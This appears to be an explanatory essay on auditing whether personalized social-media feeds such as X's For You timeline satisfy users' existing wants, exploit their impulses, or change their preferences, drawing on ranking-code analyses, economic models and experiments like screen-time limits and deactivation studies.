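# Auditing whether personalized feeds serve their users or change what they want

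## How a personalized feed works, and what it would mean for it to change a person's wants

A personalized feed is a stream of posts, videos or articles that a computer system picks and orders for one user by predicting how that user will respond to each item. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all run one. The older design, a chronological feed, lists the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, without predicting responses. Most personalized feeds predict engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, follows and watch time. Platforms can log engagement continuously for every user at almost no cost, but they have no such record of satisfaction or regret.

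Researchers mostly agree on how a personalized feed works, but they dispute whether it serves the wants a user brought to it or gives her new ones. An audit that could settle this has to measure the user as well as the feed.

### How X fills a screen

X, formerly Twitter, is a good worked example because it has published parts of its ranking code several times since 2023. In a description of the code from May 2026, X (2026) explains what happens when someone opens the For You timeline.

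The system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the others come from a search across the whole platform. For that search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

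A ranking model named Phoenix takes the user's record of past engagement and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. Liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, lingering on the post and following its author are among them. So are four unfriendly ones: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability pₖ by a weight wₖ and adds up the results:

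score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that estimating the probabilities in this formula is a forecasting task, while setting the weights is a judgment by the platform about what each reaction is worth. X revises that judgment often. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"), that X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Li and Gao note that the weight on a reply was 13.5 in the 2023 code and is now 5.0.

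The newest figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who goes through each code release with the help of an AI model. They are one person's reading of the code, so they may be inaccurate. Mick reports that a like is worth 0.708 points, a click 0.274 and a "not interested" −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August.

Suppose Phoenix predicts that a clip of two strangers arguing has a 10% chance of a like, a 20% chance of a click and a 0.1% chance of a "not interested". With those weights, and ignoring the other actions, the clip scores 0.0708 + 0.0548 − 0.0557, or about 0.070. A recipe with chances of 6%, 10% and 0.02% scores about 0.059, so the clip ranks higher. If the clip's predicted chance of a "not interested" rises to 0.2%, its score drops to 0.014 and the recipe ranks first. A very small change in a prediction can therefore reorder the feed,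 and so can a change to the weights that no user hears about.

After scoring, the system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and violence, and the system then adds advertisements.

The feed can change quickly because Phoenix takes the user's engagement history as input. Whatever she does next is added to that history, so her next screen can differ even if the model stays the same. The feed also changes more slowly as X trains the model on logged responses from its users in general.

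Each term in the formula concerns an action the user might take on the post. No term measures whether she will be glad to have seen it or what she will be like in ten weeks, so X's formula contains no explicit goal of changing anyone. A feed could still change people as a side effect, and formal models of influence describe when a system optimized for engagement would start to do so.

### Where language models take part

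Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI released openly, to process sequences of user actions instead of text. X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, which means that engineers no longer specify what makes a post relevant to a user.

Separately, a set of classifiers named Grox sorts the posts themselves into categories and checks them for spam and rule violations. Their labels can feed back into the ranking. Mick describes a new label for posts that fish for replies. According to X's note on the label, such a post gets no credit for its predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this penalty is in use, because one switch is missing from the public code.

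Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta, too, is merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta also uses language models to interpret requests that Facebook users write about their feeds.

All this makes published code less informative than it used to be. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann observes that preferences, for example for Elon Musk's posts, were visible in earlier versions of the code, whereas a transformer now selects the posts. Any preferences a trained network has are encoded in millions of learned numbers. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The August 2026 release at least added the ranking weights. But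 even complete code would only describe how the feed works, while the dispute is about how it affects users.

### Five things that can change separately

People arguing about feeds often mix up what users see, do, think and want, and how well they are doing. An invented user, Ana, helps to keep these separate. She scrolls through her feed for half an hour every night. She follows some cooks, her football club and her city's newspaper. She also tends to finish clips of strangers arguing, and wishes she didn't.

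In weeks 1 and 2, her *exposure* changes, meaning what the feed shows her. X adjusts a weight, and transfer rumours from football accounts she doesn't follow go from one post in twenty to one in five. She scrolls past them. What she likes and watches stays the same, as does everything else about her.

In weeks 3 and 4, Ana's *behaviour* changes. The feed has always offered her a diet video or two a night, and she has always skipped them. Now a cousin has taken up one of these diets, so Ana watches the videos through to see whether the claims hold up. She decides that they are nonsense, as she already thought, and doesn't want to see more. A platform that logs watch time would record a new interest. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it scares them or because they are checking it, and that watch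 time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons. In Trattner's example, someone reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results, and the feed may keep showing content about it after the friend gets good news.

In weeks 5 and 6, Ana's *belief or attitude* changes. The newspaper reports, in its usual number of posts, that the mayor has bungled the repair of a swimming pool, and Ana's opinion of the mayor sinks. She still wants the pool open. Attitudes can also outlast the exposure that produced them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) experimentally switched X's algorithm on for some users. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release on the work, reports a shift towards more conservative opinions that persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. This is evidence about political attitudes, and it doesn't show whether those users came to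 want different things from their feeds.

In weeks 7 and 8 Ana's *preference* changes, meaning her ranking of the options open to her. If asked in week 1 to pick the next evening's viewing a day ahead, she would have chosen recipes over arguments, but by week 8 she would choose the arguments. Her nightly half hour looks the same because she was already watching the argument clips to the end, though she no longer minds watching them.

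Finally, in weeks 9 and 10, her *welfare* (how well her life is going) changes. She has moved to a shift that starts at six in the morning, and the half hour before bed now leaves her with less sleep. The posts, her habits, her opinions and her tastes are the same as in week 8.

In practice these changes overlap. A feed would respond to the diet videos with more diet videos, probably the same evening, so the change in behaviour would lead to a change in exposure. Distinguishing them still matters for evidence because, of the changes on this list, X's logs record only those in exposure and behaviour. The logs would not show the change of taste in weeks 7 and 8, which is at the centre of the dispute.

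### The loop in symbols

The index t counts weeks. The *feed policy* π is the whole procedure that turns a user's record into a screen of posts. In week t, the feed shows the items xₜ and the user takes the actions aₜ. Her *state* sₜ is everything about her that affects how she responds, including her beliefs, habits, mood and preferences. Her preferences also have their own symbol, θₜ. The platform's record of her up to week t is hₜ, and eₜ stands for events outside the feed, such as the cousin's diet. If we ignore chance, the loop has four steps.

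- The policy picks items from the record: xₜ = π(hₜ).
- The user responds according to her state: aₜ = r(sₜ, xₜ).
- The record grows: hₜ₊₁ is hₜ with xₜ and aₜ added.
- The user may come out different: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ, aₜ, eₜ).

The policy has no access to her state, sₜ. It works from the record, which reflects her state only through her actions.

Much of the theory leaves out the last step. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, start from a deliberately idealized recommender in which each user and each item is a point in a space of numbers, and the match between the two points is the user's utility, the economist's measure of how much she values the item. They also assume that her preferences never change, so θₜ is the same every week. The best policy is then simply to give each user the item with the closest match. They call these assumptions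 unrealistic and spend the rest of the paper relaxing them. Because θ is fixed, the idealized model can't be used to study whether a feed changes what people want. It also can't represent a clip that Ana watches and regrets, since it treats match and utility as the same thing.

### Why a shift needs a baseline

Tastes change for reasons other than the feed, such as ageing, elections and conversations with colleagues. Comparing Ana in week 1 with Ana in week 10 therefore mixes the effect of the feed with the effects of everything in eₜ. To separate them, we have to say what she would have been like in week 10 without the feed.

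An *induced preference shift* is a change in a user's preferences that would not have happened under a stated *baseline*. The baseline, π₀, is the feed, or the absence of a feed, that we compare with π. θₜ(π) is Ana's preferences in week t if she has had π from the start, and θₜ(π₀) is her preferences in the same week if she has had π₀ instead. The induced shift is the difference between the two. Her starting state and outside events must be the same in both cases.

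The measured effect of a feed on a person's wants can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose Ana chooses between a recipe and an argument clip ten times a week, each time a day ahead. In week 1 she picks the clip twice. In week 10, with the For You feed, she picks it six times. With no feed, she would have picked it three times that week, because an election is coming and everyone at work is arguing. With a chronological feed, she would have picked it five times, because the accounts she follows post plenty of quarrels. Her taste has moved by four choices in ten, but the induced shift is three compared with no feed and one compared with the chronological feed. One person could report that "the algorithm" changed Ana's taste and another that it hardly mattered, both using these numbers.

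A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because it shows the accounts a person follows, and she may have found many of them through the personalized feed, which predicts, among other things, whether she will follow an account. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe Ana living through both sets of ten weeks. Researchers instead randomly assign many people to one feed or the other and compare the groups. They can then estimate the average shift, but they learn little about any one person.

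Much of the evidence on feeds comes from cheaper methods, such as simulated accounts. A *simulated account*, or sock puppet, is an account that researchers run according to a set rule or persona to record what the platform shows it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes 1,120 simulated accounts on X during the 2024 US election. For these accounts, the For You feed amplified toxic posts by 39.2% relative to the chronological feed.

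In a *data donation*, users give researchers their own platform records, by exporting them or by installing a tool that logs what they see. The records cover what real people saw and did, but researchers also need a survey to find out what the donors believe or want.

Ana's half hour of arguments a night would fit any of the three views of personalized feeds. The first is that feeds find and satisfy wants people already have. The second is that feeds exploit impulses people would, on reflection, rather not act on. The third is that feeds change the wants themselves, so a contented user may be someone whose tastes have moved towards whatever the feed supplies.

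## The view that feeds give people what they already want

Perhaps Ana watches strangers argue because she enjoys it. She wishes she didn't, but nobody forces her, and she could search for recipes in ten seconds. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people want from what they choose. Applied to feeds, this means that a person's viewing history is the best available guide to what she wants, and that a feed built on it serves her.

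The idea began in 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to derive the theory of demand from observable choices because nobody could measure utility. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that later economists worked out how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices, and that they now use such functions to predict choices in situations they haven't observed. Phoenix, X's ranking model, similarly uses past clicks to predict how users will respond to posts they haven't seen.

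According to Tech Policy Press' *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design*, YouTube's use of watch time rests on the assumptions that people want to spend the time they spend and that what they want is best for them. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), researchers at Meta, write more cautiously that watching a video or liking a post gives the system "hints" about a user's preferences.

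The case for deferring to people's choices is that they know most about their own circumstances and live with the results. Ana knows what sort of day she has had, and the half hour she spends is her own. She can tell a survey that she would like more documentaries without giving anything up, but to watch one she has to miss the football. An outsider who wants to overrule her has to say what she really wants and how they know. Behavioural economists have tried to do this through *preference purification*, working out what a person would choose if she made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method assumes a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell and never explains that agent's psychology. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that one can make sense of purification without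 an inner agent. Even if Beck is right, a platform or regulator that purified the preferences of millions of strangers could get their wants badly wrong.

Feeds also do work that users can't do for themselves. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, argue that an unfiltered set of options is generally not a useful benchmark, because selecting and ordering are part of the service. They add that a platform may steer people towards whatever earns it more. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, ran an experiment with an algorithm that optimized for the user's utility alone. After Schleef had elicited people's preferences, the algorithm led them to options with higher expected value. Participants were willing to pay for better recommendations, but they underestimated the gain. If the same holds for feeds, users'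 staying with a feed is weak evidence that it is a good one.

Researchers can also test whether choices are the best evidence. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past reviews from Amazon and Goodreads, along with descriptions of items. It recommended about as well as a conventional system trained on around a million interactions, and combining the two kinds of evidence worked better than either alone. But the test measured how well each method predicted choices, so it can't show that words are a better guide than actions to what is good for someone. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) comes closer to that question because it studies ratings. It reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. This supports deferring to people about their tastes, though it favours their forecasts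 over what a system infers from their clicks.

### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Deference gets harder to defend if tastes can change, since Ana's choices in week 10 may express a taste that the feed gave her. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) avoid this problem with a radical proposal that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They would have economists explain changes in behaviour by changes in incomes or prices, including prices that are not on any label.

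In their theory, people don't get utility directly from what they buy or watch. They combine it with time and skill to produce the things they ultimately care about, such as music appreciation. Utility depends on music appreciation, M, and everything else, Z:

U = U(M, Z)

A listener produces appreciation from hours of listening, n, and from a stock of knowledge and practice, K, which Stigler and Becker call *consumption capital*:

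M = M(n, K)

More capital makes each hour more rewarding. Listening also builds capital, so K in week t depends on past appreciation and on education, E:

Kₜ = F(Mₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₂, …, Eₜ)

The function U stays the same throughout. As K grows, what usually falls is the effective price of appreciation:

price of M = (value of an hour ÷ extra M from one more hour) − A

Here A is the value of the listening time that today's learning will save later.

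Suppose the feed shows Ana some flamenco, which is new to her. She has ten free hours a week. Let M = K × n, let each hour spent on other things produce one unit of Z, and let U = 2√M + Z. This example leaves out A for simplicity. At first K is 1. One hour of flamenco and nine hours of other things give her a utility of 2 + 9 = 11, the most she can get. Four hours of flamenco would give her 4 + 6 = 10.

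Some months later she recognizes the singers and can follow the rhythms, and K has risen to 4. One hour would now give her 4 + 9 = 13, but four hours give 8 + 6 = 14, which is the best she can do. She listens four times as much as before and tells her friends that she has fallen in love with flamenco. Her utility function hasn't changed, but a unit of appreciation now takes her fifteen minutes instead of an hour.

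The theory also covers habits that become less rewarding with repetition. Stigler and Becker call an addiction harmful when consumption reduces capital, as when each dose of heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose Ana wants a fixed amount of amusement from argument clips each night, and repetition halves the amusement she gets per minute. She will watch for twice as long to get the same amusement. A platform would record rising watch time for both the flamenco and the argument clips.

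Stigler and Becker suggest telling such cases apart by how strongly people respond to a higher price, with a strong response suggesting a beneficial addiction and a weak response suggesting a harmful one. A researcher could, for example, add a permanent, announced delay before every clip on one topic. On this theory, people should watch much less flamenco but only slightly fewer arguments.

Stigler and Becker use "harmful" as a technical term. They hold that a heroin user who correctly foresees the consequences is better off than if someone prevented the use. A similar defence of feeds therefore depends on users foreseeing the consequences. It doesn't cover Ana if she sits down for ten minutes and is surprised, every night, to have stayed for thirty.

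### A feed that introduces new topics

A defender of feeds can use this theory to explain why users come to like unfamiliar topics. Ana's growing fondness for flamenco doesn't prove that the feed manipulated her, since a good music teacher would have had the same effect. Stigler and Becker extend the argument to advertising, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had said creates wants. They answer that advertising changes how much of a commodity the buyer believes she gets from a product. If a product costs p and she believes that it yields g units of the commodity, each unit costs her p/g, and a successful advertisement lowers that price by raising g. A caption that explains what a guitarist is doing could work in the same way.

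But the belief may be false. A video that wrongly promises weight loss makes health seem easier to achieve, just as an accurate one would. So even if Ana's tastes stayed fixed, the feed might not have served her.

The theory also doesn't favour ranking by predicted engagement. Ana gets little from flamenco when it is new to her, so a system that predicts her next response will tend to pick things she already knows how to enjoy. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, reports on a related model by Samsun Knight, a marketing professor at the University of Toronto. In Knight's model, a platform that pursues immediate engagement can predict choices very accurately and still become less satisfying, because repeated exposure changes people's tastes.

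An article from the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that Stigler and Becker merely relabel changes of taste as changes in capital. Stigler and Becker maintain that their version yields predictions, such as the one about prices, that "her tastes changed" does not. They concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and that they can't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

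The disagreement is partly about words. If a preference is a ranking of the clips Ana could watch tomorrow evening, then her preferences have changed, and the feed may have caused the change. Stigler and Becker would use "tastes" only for her ranking of the underlying commodities. Under either definition, it is still a factual question whether she learned something that makes the clips more rewarding.

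### Audiences that existed before the videos

The same dispute arose over right-wing politics on YouTube, where journalists and some scholars blamed the recommender for turning moderate viewers into extremists. In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) propose a supply-and-demand explanation. On the supply side, one person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour, and the recommender gives unknown creators a chance against established ones. Fans can also pay creators directly, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson at one point made more than $33,000 a month from donations.

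To explain the demand, Munger and Phillips point to unemployment, isolation, distrust of mainstream media, and the many hours in which people can listen but not read. Before YouTube, little of the available media matched these people's views. In an early version of their paper, which Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes, Munger and Phillips wrote that "the audience already existed" for white nationalist video.

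Munger and Phillips sorted YouTube channels into conservative, "Alt-Lite" and openly white nationalist "Alt-Right" groups, and tracked their production and viewership over time. Viewership of the extreme right had been falling since mid-2017, well before January 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to demote such videos. Most of the later growth came from mainstream conservatives joining the platform.

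The initial decline began before the 2019 change, so that change can't have caused it. But the timing reveals little about how the audience formed before 2017, when the recommender was already running, and total views don't separate long-standing sympathizers from converts. Munger and Phillips acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish the videos' persuasive effect from the circumstances that lead people to them. They also discuss Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), who found that many people commenting on Alt-Right videos had earlier commented on videos from other camps. Radicalization would produce that pattern, but so would people who already held extreme views moving to videos that matched those views more closely as they became available.

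In *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024), Munger treats audience measurement as the key mechanism, with creators seeing their views and likes and adapting to them. This explains how supply follows demand, but it weakens the account as a defence of the feed, because creators can measure demand only among people who have come across their videos, often through the recommender.

### From choice to welfare

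Even if every audience had existed beforehand, a defender would still need an argument that a feed that predicts what people choose is good for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender research has no such argument. Researchers commonly describe recommenders as estimating users' preferences in order to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this description is also a moral justification, since it treats satisfying preferences as the measure of welfare. Yet the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, or of which preferences matter for welfare. It relies instead on economic theories that, in their view, behavioural science and philosophy have since overturned.

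Inferring preferences from choices can be wrong. Beck discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Inferring that Sam likes wasabi would lead to bad predictions about what Sam will eat next. Ana's case is similar, because she watched the diet videos to check a claim. Beck adds that if a preference is only a pattern of choices, it can't explain those choices, because "she watched it because she prefers it" would just mean that she watched it. Some philosophers, including Johanna Thoma, defend using "preference" in this narrow sense in economics. That may be good enough for prediction, but a pattern of clicks doesn't by itself show that anyone is better off.

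Khosrowi and Beck also raise concerns about feedback loops and self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose Ana likes two clips equally. The system predicts a 12% chance that she will click on one and a 10% chance for the other, so it puts the first at the top of her screen and the second far down. If she clicks on whatever is at the top 30% of the time and on anything lower down 5% of the time, she will seem from the log to like the first clip six times as much. Engineers can correct for position by shuffling the clips on some screens, but that wouldn't undo a taste that had grown because of what the system showed her earlier.

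Inferring what is good for people from what they prefer is also risky. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that two people who visit the same places can weigh enjoyment against the cost of the trip differently. It concludes that a system that learns about one person from others who behave alike may misjudge what is good for her. Two people who watch the same clips at midnight may likewise differ in how much the lost sleep matters to them.

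The best reply for defenders of feeds is to stop claiming that feeds maximize welfare. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) says that Infante and colleagues want policy to make it easier for people to choose rather than to satisfy their purified preferences. Hausman questions that position, but defenders of feeds could adopt it. They could then argue that a feed makes things easier to find, that the user can scroll past them, and that nobody has to decide what is good for her. Critics who would overrule her would then need the theory of welfare that Khosrowi and Beck find missing.

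This reply replaces the claim "it gives people what they want" with a weaker one, "it leaves people free". Even the weaker claim is only partly true of a feed, because Ana chooses among posts that the system has already chosen. The reply applies much better to a feed whose ranking she can select or adjust than to one she can only scroll through or close.

### What the view predicts

If feeds mostly satisfy existing wants, those wants should show up in searches, subscriptions and requests to creators before the feed responds to them. Munger proposed a test of this kind in a project for the SSRC's *Social Data Research Fellowship*, which would check whether the comments on a channel's earlier videos predict the content of its later ones. On this view, removing the recommender should also make viewing less convenient without changing what people look for. Counterfactual bots, browsing panels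 and Meta's 2020 experiments all provide evidence on that prediction.

On this view, any growth in a liking should come from learning, whatever the source. Someone who learned about flamenco from a friend should end up listening about as much as someone who learned the same things from a feed. To test this, researchers would have to measure learning separately, for instance by asking people to tell styles apart. Otherwise a defender could attribute any change to unmeasured learning, and the theory would predict nothing. If feeds change tastes directly, liking could rise with exposure even when people learn nothing.

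People's choices a day ahead should also match what they then watch. Ana fails this test in week 1, because she would pick recipes for the next evening but then watch the arguments to the end.

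## The view that feeds serve impulses over considered wishes

In week 1 the feed has not had time to change what Ana wants. It has predicted her behaviour correctly, but she has still spent the evening in a way she wouldn't have chosen the day before.

On this second view, engagement reflects impulses rather than *considered preferences*. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines a considered preference as the choice a person would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Philosophers dispute whether such preferences are a person's "true" ones. Experiments can test whether they differ from what people click on, and by how much.

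### A model with two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. This could mean that the guest loves chips and the host should refill the bowl, or that the guest can't stop eating them and the host should move it. The paper's model puts a platform in the host's position and assumes that its only goal is to make its users happy. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users' behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

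A user watches items one after another, and two systems in her mind share control over when she stops. To the reflective system, each item is worth v on average, and watching means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to her.

The impulsive system reacts only to the item in front of the user. With probability p, the item triggers this system, and she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The reflective system decides whether she leaves only when an item fails to trigger the impulsive one.

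A session therefore has two parts. Until she has had enough, she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she stays for as long as items keep hooking her, which is p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective system keeps her off the platform altogether.

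Let W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, and let the platform vary only the moreishness of its clips.

| Moreishness (p) | Average clips per session | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| higher | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A platform that judged its feeds by session length would choose the fourth row, where she watches three times as much as in the first and gets nothing out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always climbs steadily until the user abruptly goes "cold turkey". Her v, W and q are the same in every row, so her wants haven't changed.

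Moreishness isn't always bad. If the clips that hook people are also more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + p, the value to her rises from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, then falls back to 10 by p = 0.8. Sessions keep getting longer as p rises, so the platform can't tell from their length when to stop raising it. A feed can also waste time without exploiting any impulse, for example by stretching one short lesson over a series of videos.

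Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which case applies. This works if the platform asks how long people wanted to stay. In the third row, Ana would say five clips and the log would show nine. Asking how satisfied she was after each session could mislead the platform. With p and q both at 0.8, a session of t clips is worth 1.5 + 0.5t on average under their formulas, so she would be more satisfied after long sessions. These tend to fall on evenings when she had more appetite. The platform might conclude that it should lengthen sessions further, although raising p from 0 to 0.8 had cut her average value from 10 to 6. It would have to compare one feed with another to notice that loss.

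### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made such a comparison on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the engagement-based timeline would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

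Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers typically spread), but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the ranked timeline contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents and left readers feeling worse about them.

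Usage figures favour the ranking far more clearly. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline and who saw about 38% fewer posts a day in late 2021. The two-system model would predict a large effect on use and almost none on ratings if the ranking made the feed more moreish. But the same pattern could arise if the ranked tweets were no better individually but more varied as a set, so that people took longer to tire of them. In the model, that would be a rise in q, which would benefit users.

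The audit therefore supports a narrow version of the view. Twitter's ranking served people's stated wishes badly on politics, but overall it served them about as well as a chronological timeline. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers surveyed them about a single moment.

### Limits that people set on themselves

People give up nothing when they rate a feed, so restricting their own use is stronger evidence of what they want. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random 60% of participants could also set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the app stopped working, and most people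 couldn't override the block immediately.

Participants were not paid to use the tool, but 78% set limits that cut them off and were still doing so in the final weeks. Participants' app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

People who always did what they planned would have no use for such limits. Allcott and colleagues model the conflict between plan and action with one extra term. Beforehand, a person values x minutes of use at u(x). When the time comes, she chooses as if the value were u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of the temptation, so she watches more than she intended.

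A second random group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, past use doesn't affect current use, so use would return to normal immediately. Allcott and colleagues add habit to their model, so that accumulated past use raises later demand. With both temptation and habit included, they estimate that people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day (31%) less.

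Temptation directly accounts for only part of the 48 minutes. Allcott and colleagues' conservative estimate without habit is 22 minutes, the amount that the limits saved, which leaves more than half to habit. If using an app today raises demand for it tomorrow, this explanation starts to resemble the third view, on which feeds change what people want. It could also resemble the first. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that habit formation alone needn't hurt anyone, because it may reflect learning, as with Ana and flamenco.

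Self-control problems also affect users unevenly. According to the brief, they added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Allcott and colleagues value the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. On these numbers, the loss described by the impulse view is real, but most people are still better off having these services.

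The brief also reports that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The experiment can't support or refute a claim about design, because it changed how long people could use the apps but not how the feeds were ranked. It also took place before short-video feeds spread across platforms. The researchers guided participants in setting their limits, and they think the effect would have been smaller without that guidance.

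### Users who would pay to be rid of a platform

People can also regret using a platform even when they have perfect self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. Users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their own TikTok account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform, and $47 for Instagram. If we infer people's welfare from their choices, as is usual, both platforms were doing them a lot of good.

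The students then priced a different deal, in which all participating students at their university would deactivate their accounts together. This time, TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24 for the joint deactivation, and Instagram users $6. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would rather have had the platform gone. Navigation apps, which the researchers tested for comparison, kept a clearly positive value.

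When a student's friends are on a platform, she is better off joining than staying off, but she would be better off still if nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap* and point out that fully rational people can get caught in it. In a later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report why people kept using platforms they wished did not exist. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram, and fewer people named addiction.

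The study is good evidence that heavy use can coincide with low or negative welfare, but poor evidence that impulse is the reason. Even a feed that followed a student's considered wishes perfectly would leave her in the trap while her friends stayed. The prices may not hold for the wider public. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and participants estimated about a 45% chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would go ahead.

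### Feeds built from written wishes

If clicks are misleading, a platform could ask people what they want and build the feed from their answers. El Malki and colleagues, at Princeton and the Swiss university EPFL, built a system called Bonsai that does this for the social network Bluesky. The user describes a feed in ordinary words. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of rules about what to include or limit, and the user can edit both. The system then collects posts, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10 against the rules. Bonsai removes posts that score 0 and orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user chooses.

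Fifteen Bluesky users tried the system for a median of eleven days and built 36 feeds. Annotators checked 420 posts against the users' written wishes, judging 70% relevant and saying 7% should have been kept out. One participant enjoyed being able to like a post without the like counting as a request for more of the same.

Stating wishes took effort. Four participants kept refining their feeds and found it worthwhile, and five were content with roughly the first version. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. Some participants, such as one who asked for posts that suited their sense of humour, could recognize what they wanted but couldn't describe it. All but one of the fifteen were academics, and the study had no control group. It shows that people can steer a feed with words, but not whether they are better off for it.

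*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compares a baseline feed with feeds that a system built from participants' interview answers about what they wanted to see. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in the interview-based feeds, against 50% in the baseline, and disapproved of 22%, against 28%. The interview-based feeds were an improvement, but participants still disapproved of more than a fifth of the posts in them.

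### Whether stated wishes are any truer than clicks

Someone who defends clicks as a measure of what users want can reply that much of this evidence measures people's self-image. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper on language models, summarizes the usual worry from economics and marketing that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. For example, Ana might ask for recipes because she would like to be someone who cooks.

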